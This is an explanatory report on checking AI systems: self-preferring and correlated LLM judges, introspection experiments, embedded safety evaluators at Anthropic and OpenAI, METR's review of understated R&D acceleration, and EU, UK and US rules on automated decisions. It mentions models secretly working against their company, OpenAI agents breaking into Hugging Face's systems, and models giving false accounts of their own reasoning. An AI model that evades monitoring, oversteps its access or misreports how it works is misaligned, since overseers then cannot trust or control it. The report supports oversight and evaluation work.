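
Operators often use a second model as a judge. The judge may be the same model in a new conversation, in which case it may favour its own work. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises the early evidence. The central study, by Panickssery and colleagues in 2024, found that leading models could often recognise their own summaries of news articles and rated them more highly than others did. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew.

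A model may prefer its own answers because they are correct. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model competing with a much weaker one could correctly vote for itself every time. The paper's fairer test takes questions that the judge itself got wrong and compares how often it votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for another model's. If the two rates are equal, the judge is bad at these questions but not biased towards itself. Only about half of the apparent cases of self-preference remained statistically significant under this test.

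Altering the judge's internal activity while it is choosing can reduce the bias that remains. In *Breaking the Mirror*, this removed up to 97 percent of the judge's unjustified votes for itself, but the method was unreliable when the judge's own answer really was better. Using a judge from another company may not be enough either. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of feedback written by people and by models, cites evidence of what it calls "familiarity bias", a tendency of judges to favour any text that resembles what they would have written, whoever wrote it.

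An unbiased judge can still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more than others. So did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. An operator who switches to a more accurate judge may therefore get one whose errors overlap more with the system's.

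Some of this agreement comes from flaws in the test rather than the models. A badly worded question can lead many models to the same wrong option, and if the answer key is wrong, the best models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. The study also predates the current generation of models, but the companies train on much of the same public text, so there is little reason to expect their models to make independent errors today.

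### What shared errors do to the numbers

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong, and a second model checks them all. For half of the wrong answers, the checker makes the same mistake as the assistant and passes the answer. It catches 80 percent of the other wrong answers and wrongly flags 4 percent of the right ones.

| | Answers | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, checker shares the error | 250 | 0 | 250 |
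| Wrong, checker does not share it | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Right | 9,500 | 380 | 9,120 |
| Total | 10,000 | 580 | 9,420 |

The operator's staff review the 580 flagged answers, confirm that 200 are wrong and record an error rate of 2 percent. The true rate is 5 percent, because the checker catches only 40 percent of errors. A careful operator would allow for the errors it misses. But if she had tested the checker on mistakes it would not make itself, she would believe that it catches 80 percent of all errors, and would raise her estimate only to 2.5 percent.

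Adding a second checker can make the operator more confident in the wrong number. Suppose the second checker has the same blind spot as the first but is otherwise independent of it. It also finds 200 errors, 160 of which the first checker found. The operator can now estimate the total number of errors the way ecologists count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch more and see what share have marks. Here 80 percent of the errors the second checker found are already "marked", so the first checker seems to find 80 percent of all errors, and the estimated total is 200 ÷ 0.8 = 250. The two checkers' results appear to confirm each other, although neither checker can detect the other 250 errors. Together they find 240 of the 500 errors. If their errors had been fully independent of the assistant's and of each other, they would have found 480.

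To avoid this, the operator needs labels from another source, such as experts who check a random 500 of the 9,420 answers that the first checker passed. Since 300 of those answers are wrong, the experts should find about 16 errors in the sample, which scales up to roughly 300. Adding the 200 errors she already knows about gives an overall error rate of about 5 percent. Chance could put the estimate anywhere from about 3.5 to 6.5 percent, but even the low end would show that 2 percent was too low. The experts must have a source of knowledge other than the model, though. If they look up the answers by asking a similar assistant, their check will have the same blind spot.

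### A model's account of itself

When an operator asks a model how it reached an answer or how sure it is, the reply is more text from the same model, and it can be false even when the answer is right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of internal computations estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the school method of adding the columns and carrying the one.

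Later experiments tested whether models have any access to their internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first released in October 2025, used a method called *concept injection*. Researchers record the model's internal activity on a text in capital letters and on the same text in ordinary type, and take the difference as a pattern for the idea "all caps". They then add this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought.

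"Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" tested whether models notice when a concept is injected into their internal activations. When asked whether it detected an injected thought, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said yes and named the concept. It did so before the injection had visibly affected its writing, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. Even with the best settings, it succeeded only about 20 percent of the time. It also described the injected thought as "overly intense", which the paper warns may be an embellishment that the question encouraged.

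*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that models told about injected thoughts almost never claimed to notice one on control trials, where nothing was injected. The models had been told that half of the trials would be controls. Their reports of injections were therefore informative, not just a response to hearing that thoughts might be injected. Suppressing the models' learned tendency to refuse requests also greatly improved detection, so models may have more access to their own states than their ordinary answers reveal.

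These experiments are very different from error detection. The researchers planted something foreign and knew what it was. A false belief about a drug is part of the model's normal knowledge, and there is no reason it should stand out from the true ones.

Tests of whether models decline to answer rather than guess are closer to what an operator needs. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models hard factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Of the questions a model does not get right, the firm measures the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. This share varies widely between models.

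The spread shows that guessing is not inevitable in language models. But a model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero, so the rate means little without the number of questions the model got right. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60 percent of the rest, giving 18 wrong answers. Another answers 50 correctly and guesses on 4 percent of the rest. It gives only two wrong answers but leaves its user without help 48 times. The measure also counts every wrong answer as a guess, including those based on something false the model learned.

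### Reasons not to look

Even a good method of finding errors is useless if the operator doesn't want to use it. Michigan's agency had a financial reason not to look for errors, because it was collecting large penalties from the people its software accused. An AI company that finds a serious fault may have to delay a product, and its staff may sincerely interpret ambiguous evidence in the way that avoids the delay. Improving the model doesn't correct for these incentives, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders check for errors.

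In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to work inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it will show the evidence to outsiders who can publish their conclusions. These *embedded evaluators* differ from the outside testers companies have used for years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can watch a model during training, question staff and check whether the company keeps its promises.

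CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of access for METR, the non-profit that also took part in Anthropic's research pilot. Six METR employees have company laptops, desks and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

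OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
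| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of the company's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

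Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She values conversations with staff because "They tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the access, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, but he still welcomes the agreements as a voluntary first step.

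Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, but it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to do this work. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. Both companies also choose their evaluators, so an organisation that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

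### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that outsiders help comes from a METR project that began before the embedding programme and ran on different terms. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, including how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. If models help to build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do the research alone. This was the kind of mistake Luhmann had in mind. Anthropic could have been right about full automation and still missed the danger, which METR noticed by asking a different question.

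METR could compare the public version of the August report with a private one, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence may have been literally true, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close the company was to the threshold.

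NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's judgment that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

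METR also made its own estimate, using about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Scores on a combined index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Other reasonable assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR team settled on about 2 for tasks with clear goals, but Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

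Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate of their own acceleration, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for a training run. But anyone relying on the polls would have badly overestimated the company's progress, and the public report would have led them to underestimate it.

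### How much can outsiders see?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what was redacted. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a serious argument, but it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets to protect. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions it justifies, but a second evaluator with access to the same evidence could, without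 anyone publishing it.

Reviewers' access to information matters at least as much as their right to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. However, the reviewers had only the company's internal report to work from, so they could test its reasoning but had little chance of finding anything the company had left out or not noticed.

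Outside investigators may also reintroduce the problem of shared errors. If they use a company's models to read that company's records, they could overlook the same things the company did. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, because they had so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

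These evaluators also limit their work to whether models misbehave in training, whether safeguards work and how fast research is moving. They do not check whether an assistant gave a customer bad advice about her debts, and METR could not check this at Anthropic because customer data are off limits. The customer may discover the error herself within a month, if bailiffs come to collect the debts.

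## What does the law require operators to monitor?

Few laws require an operator to find out what happened to people after its system scored them. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed monitoring duties, but they will have little practical effect before December 2027. In the United States, large banks have nonbinding guidance, federal agencies have instructions from the White House, and medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries.

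### A hiring tool under the AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These include systems for hiring, education and policing, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. Suppose that in 2028 a German retailer starts using a new tool that scores job applicants. The software company that built the tool is the provider, and the retailer is the deployer. The tool gives one applicant 41 out of 100. The recruiter, who rarely looks at anyone below 50, rejects him.

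Article 12 requires the tool to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that the provider and the retailer can monitor it and notice risks. The Act doesn't list the fields that a hiring tool's log must contain, so a log with the time, the version and the score might be enough, even if it omitted what the recruiter did next. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the retailer to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. If the retailer judges new staff after a year in the job, it may have deleted their scores by then.

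Article 26(5) requires the retailer to monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions and to pass relevant information back. Suppose the provider updates the tool in January, and the retailer's staff notice that applicants with a gap in their employment, many of whom had been ill, now score much lower. To check whether the tool is putting disabled people at a disadvantage, the retailer needs health data, which EU law protects especially strictly. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, allows deployers to use such data when strictly necessary to detect bias. It also states that this permission does not oblige anyone to check for bias.

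If the retailer has reason to think the tool is risky even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use. It must also tell the provider and the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that oversees AI systems.

The provider has a wider view because it has many customers. If 200 employers use the tool, the provider can find out whether scores for people with employment gaps fell everywhere after the January update or only at the retailer. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 72*, the provider's main duty is to run a *post-market monitoring system* that "actively and systematically" collects data on the tool's performance for as long as the tool is in use. The provider must use these data to check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. It must also write a monitoring plan. The article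 requires the monitoring to be proportionate to the risks, but sets no sample size, testing interval or acceptable error rate.

Some faults must also be reported to the authorities. The Act's definition of a *serious incident*, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The rejected applicant was not injured, but his case could still count if the tool had discriminated against him because of a disability.

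According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the tool caused or probably caused it. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident. If the retailer recognises the discrimination on March 1 and tells the provider, as it must, the report is due no later than March 16. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread breach of EU law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that is short of time can send an incomplete report first.

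The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It may not change the tool in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities, so it can't fix the January update before reporting the fault. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. If the provider also built the general-purpose model the tool runs on, the report usually goes to the Commission's AI Office instead.

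Serious incidents are hard to recognise. A low score is not a serious incident until somebody concludes that it broke discrimination law, and courts may take years to decide that. The European Commission published draft advice on such questions with *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The final version was due in August 2025 but had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) came out the following summer. Article 73 does not require anyone to send the incident report to the applicant.

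### Do the monitoring duties apply yet?

Under the original Act, the rules for hiring tools and other listed high-risk uses would have applied from August 2, 2026. The amending regulation moved that date to December 2, 2027, and moved the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. But the delay provision lists only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections specify which systems are high-risk, set the technical requirements, including logging, and set out the general duties of providers and deployers. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which is not listed.

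Some trackers of the law therefore treat these two articles as already applicable. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists them as in force since August 2, 2026 for AI in many regulated products and describes this as bringing the duties forward. The original Act had postponed the high-risk classification of these products "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, but the new wording postpones only the three sections.

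The European Commission took a different view when it presented its proposal to national officials. It explained in *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) that no system legally counts as high-risk until Section 1 applies. Duties elsewhere in the Act may already apply, but they have no practical effect because nobody is subject to them yet. The Commission's example was the right to an explanation in Article 86, not monitoring, and the proposal later changed in other ways. But the final law delays the same three sections, so the same reasoning applies to Articles 72 and 73.

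The Commission's reading is more convincing. Article 72 requires a provider to check its system against the requirements of Section 2, which do not apply yet, and to put the monitoring plan in technical documentation that Section 2 also governs. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on the plan, including a template. That deadline is three months before the rules for hiring tools start, and would be more than a year late if providers already needed plans. Still, the Commission's slides do not bind the courts. A cautious provider could start reporting serious incidents now, but it might struggle to find an authority to report to. The Future of Privacy Forum found that several member states had not yet appointed authorities for some AI systems.

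Many existing systems will stay outside the rules after 2027. If a provider lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system into use before the relevant start date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A private employer could therefore use a hiring tool from 2026 indefinitely, even as its pool of applicants changes. Such a change makes monitoring more necessary, but it doesn't end the exemption because the tool's design stays the same. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

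### The arguments over burden and delay

Industry argues that the delay was needed because companies could not prepare for rules whose details were missing. The technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late, and many national authorities were set up late. The European Parliament and Council accepted that this had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the 2026 date risked a large and unjustified rise in costs. For example, a small company might have paid for a logging system in 2026 and then had to rebuild it when the standard appeared.

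Companies also objected to uniform paperwork. The original Act allowed the European Commission to impose a single template for monitoring plans, but the new template is voluntary. The change is sensible up to a point, since a firm that scores job applicants needs different data from one that reads X-rays. In its answers to questions from businesses, the Commission says that extending smaller firms' concessions to mid-sized ones will make the rules easier for another 8,250 companies.

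The case for consumers is that people applying for jobs and loans now must wait 16 more months for the Act's logging and monitoring duties to cover the systems that score them. The exemption for older systems can extend that wait for years. If a tool wrongly rejects someone in 2026 and nobody logs the score, an investigator in 2028 can't recreate the record. The exemption also gives providers a reason to sell their systems before the deadline and to avoid redesigning them afterwards.

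The delay is easier to justify for the technical requirements than for incident reports. A provider may need a standard to know how accurate its system should be, but it doesn't need one to report a death to a regulator. Legislators could have required incident reports for an interim list of systems while the standards were being prepared. Existing laws on product safety, discrimination and data protection apply in the meantime, but they don't produce the same reports about AI.

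### American banks

US bank regulators have long asked banks to monitor their models. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). They expect the new version, known as SR 26-2, to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes three main checks on a model in use. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with actual results, such as expected with actual defaults. *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. *Effective challenge* is criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The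 lawyer who advised against Michigan's fraud rules apparently did not have enough standing to get them changed.

The same checks apply to models that a bank buys. A vendor may refuse to reveal its code or data, but the bank can still compare the model's outputs with its own customers' repayments. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year. The new version sets no fixed frequency for these checks, which depends instead on the model, the available data and how much the bank relies on the model.

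Banks don't have to follow the guidance, which states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor control of a model leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. That threat gives a bank a reason to find errors that could cost it a lot of money, but much less reason to look for creditworthy people it refused, because the guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences and does not discuss the missing outcome data for refused applicants.

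The guidance also excludes generative AI and *agentic* AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. Banks are expected to choose suitable controls for these themselves. The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit score but not a chatbot that gives a customer false information about her mortgage. The exclusion avoids applying old methods to systems that have no single outcome to check, but it leaves banks without shared principles for some of their least predictable software. Simple rule-based software is outside the guidance too.

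### Federal agencies

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules cover *high-impact* AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely impact before using it. It must then monitor the system for poor performance and harm, including problems caused by changes in the data or in how staff use the system. Where appropriate, the agency must also offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

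Putting monitoring and appeals in the same list of duties is useful because successful appeals can point to errors that affected other people too. But the memorandum does not state that link, and an agency could run a good appeals office that had no contact with the people who monitor the software.

Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. They have to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver, for example because compliance would seriously obstruct a critical operation. They also have to publish yearly inventories of their AI systems. People can learn from an inventory that a system exists, but it is weak evidence of compliance, since each agency describes its own work and doesn't have to publish the system's error rate.

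### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies heavily on reports of harm. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could do so if the malfunction happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The FDA publishes reports in a searchable database that outside researchers can read.

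These rules work for equipment failures that staff can see, such as a pump that stops or a wire that breaks, but AI software can fail without anyone noticing. When Epic's first sepsis model missed a case, it raised no alarm, so a doctor treating the patient would have had little reason to suspect the software and report the failure.

A small number of adverse event reports is poor evidence that an AI device is safe. The FDA warns against using its database of these reports to calculate how often devices cause harm, because many events go unreported and nobody knows how many times each device was used. Planned monitoring would provide some of the missing data, but few of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA have a plan for it.

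### Who has to look, and who sees the result

| Rules | Who looks | At what | How often | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider, with help from the deployer | Performance, compliance and serious incidents | Throughout the system's life, at no set interval; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | The provider; authorities receive incident reports |
| SR 26-2 (not binding) | Bank | Outputs against real outcomes | Depends on the model | The bank and its supervisors |
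| M-25-21 | Federal agency | Performance and harm to people | Periodically | The agency and OMB; the public sees an inventory |
| FDA reporting rules | Manufacturer and hospital | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | After each event, usually within 10 or 30 days | The FDA and, for many reports, the public |

Only the bank guidance explicitly describes comparing outputs with real outcomes, and banks don't have to follow it. The AI Act comes close, because it defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A provider whose tool is meant to pick good employees can hardly measure that without checking how well the people it picked do their jobs. But the Act doesn't explicitly require this, and a provider might only check that the tool's scores agree with recruiters' opinions.

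None of these rules would clearly have covered MiDAS, Michigan's fraud system. M-25-21 applies to federal agencies, and MiDAS belonged to a state. The bank guidance would have excluded MiDAS even at a bank, because the system mostly followed fixed rules. The AI Act treats systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk, but its introduction excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a European benefits office with the same questionnaire and ten-day deadline could argue that it was not using AI.

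## What legal rights does a person have to contest an automated decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an organisation uses software to make an important decision from someone's personal data. It covers software that only follows fixed rules, which the AI Act may not cover. In the United States, when a state agency accuses someone and takes their property, the Constitution entitles them to notice and a hearing. Private companies have no such constitutional duty, so their customers depend on a patchwork of other laws.

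The loan applicant whose file contains another woman's $8,000 debt scored 62 percent, and the bank requires 70. In some places the law lets her make the bank decide again, but in others she can only have the debt removed or find out why the bank refused her.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if she has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it. Stricter rules protect sensitive data, such as health records.

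A bank that relies on contract or consent to automate a decision must let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the automation, that law must provide suitable safeguards, so a benefits claimant's rights can differ from a bank customer's and can vary by country.

The bank must also tell her that it makes automated decisions, and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. It normally has one month to respond to a request, or three if the request is complex. If it doesn't comply, she can complain to the national data protection authority, which can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. She can also sue for compensation.

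Article 22 barely defines the review. It doesn't specify what evidence the human reviewer must look at or when the bank must change its decision.

### Two rulings on credit scores

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed a gap that arose because banks often buy scores from credit agencies. A German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it made no decisions, since the lender chose whether to lend. But the lender didn't know how the score was calculated, so it couldn't explain it, and under SCHUFA's argument nobody would have owed the applicant an explanation.

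The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, which an organisation can breach even if nobody objects. However, the ruling leaves unclear how heavily a lender must rely on the score. A bank that refuses everyone below a cutoff plainly meets the test, but one that weighs the score against an interview and three years of accounts may not.

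A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with explanations. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court decided that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. The loan applicant's bank could tell her, for example, that her score would have been 74 percent without the $8,000 debt, so that she would know what to contest.

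Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't exempt trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. This is a sensible compromise, but few people will take a company to court when the dispute is over a €10 phone contract.

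### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The new wording would have stated when organisations may make fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. Regulators can currently object that automating a decision is not "necessary" for a contract, such as a loan, because a human could have made the decision. The proposal would have ruled out that objection.

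EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change would have made automation easier to justify but kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. It therefore mattered more to people who want to avoid an automated decision than to those who want to challenge one.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, did not adopt the idea. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council's presidency circulated a further text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), on May 21. The existing Article 22 stays in force unless the Council and the European Parliament agree to change it. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the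 Wheel to the Referee*, complained that the Council's version of the wider reform gave more power of interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

### An explanation without an appeal

Article 22 does not apply if a human genuinely makes the decision with a model's advice. The AI Act covers some of these cases. Article 26(11) requires deployers of the high-risk systems on the Act's list, which includes credit scoring and hiring, to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

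Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation and does not require the deployer to reconsider its decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same explanation. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. The authority must take complaints into account when it plans its inspections, but it does not have to settle the complainant's case. The duty to inform people starts in December 2027, and on the Commission's reading the right to an explanation has no practical effect before then.

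The AI Act provides no appeal because it is mainly a product safety law. The Commission's 2021 proposal gave individuals no rights, and the European Parliament pushed for the rights to an explanation and to complain. People were meant to use the explanation to exercise rights under other laws, for example by suing for discrimination. This works only if another law gives them such a right. For example, an applicant may learn that a hiring tool's low score counted heavily against him, but if a recruiter made the final choice, he has no general EU right to a second decision.

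Borrowers have more protection under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which countries were due to apply from November 20, 2026. It gives people a right to human intervention whenever a credit check *involves* automated processing of their data. They can ask for an explanation, give their views and request a review of both the assessment and the refusal. The loan applicant would therefore do better to rely on this directive than on the AI Act.

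### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people the most complete right of appeal, but only against online platforms. Suppose software on a social network mistakes a photograph of a mastectomy scar for pornography and deletes it. The platform must tell the user why it deleted the photograph and whether it used automated means. Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise how the platform handles complaints, and it can't decide them by software alone. If she is right, it must restore the photograph without undue delay. Someone who reports a post has the same right to complain if the platform decides to keep it.

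Article 21 also lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, for little or no money. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform must take part in good faith, but the decision does not bind it. Small companies are generally exempt from these duties. National regulators enforce the duties, along with the Commission for the largest platforms, and fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

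### The United Kingdom's version

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament replaced Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make significant decisions by software alone without showing that the decision is necessary for a contract, that the person consented or that a specific law allows it. They still need an ordinary legal ground for using the data. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

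In exchange, the organisation must provide the same safeguards whichever ground it relies on. It must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The general time limit for requests is one month, and the UK's data protection regulator enforces the rules. A British loan applicant has therefore lost most of her protection against automated decision-making, but can still demand a review afterwards. This arrangement is worse for people who never find out that software refused them or don't have time to object.

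### Credit rights in the United States

American credit law applies the same rules whether a human or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If it relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it used and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors.

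The loan applicant can use these rights to get the debt removed from her credit report. She reads in the letter that the bank refused her because of an unpaid account, orders the report, and tells the agency that the account belongs to someone else. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, or 45 in some cases, and must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify. If it fails to investigate properly, she can sue. Federal and state authorities can enforce both laws.

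But these laws don't oblige the bank to reconsider. She has to apply again, possibly at a higher interest rate. If the report had been accurate and the bank's model had underestimated her creditworthiness, she would have had nothing to dispute. The right is also limited to credit files and similar reports, so it would not help her if the error were in data the bank had collected itself.

### California and Colorado from January 2027

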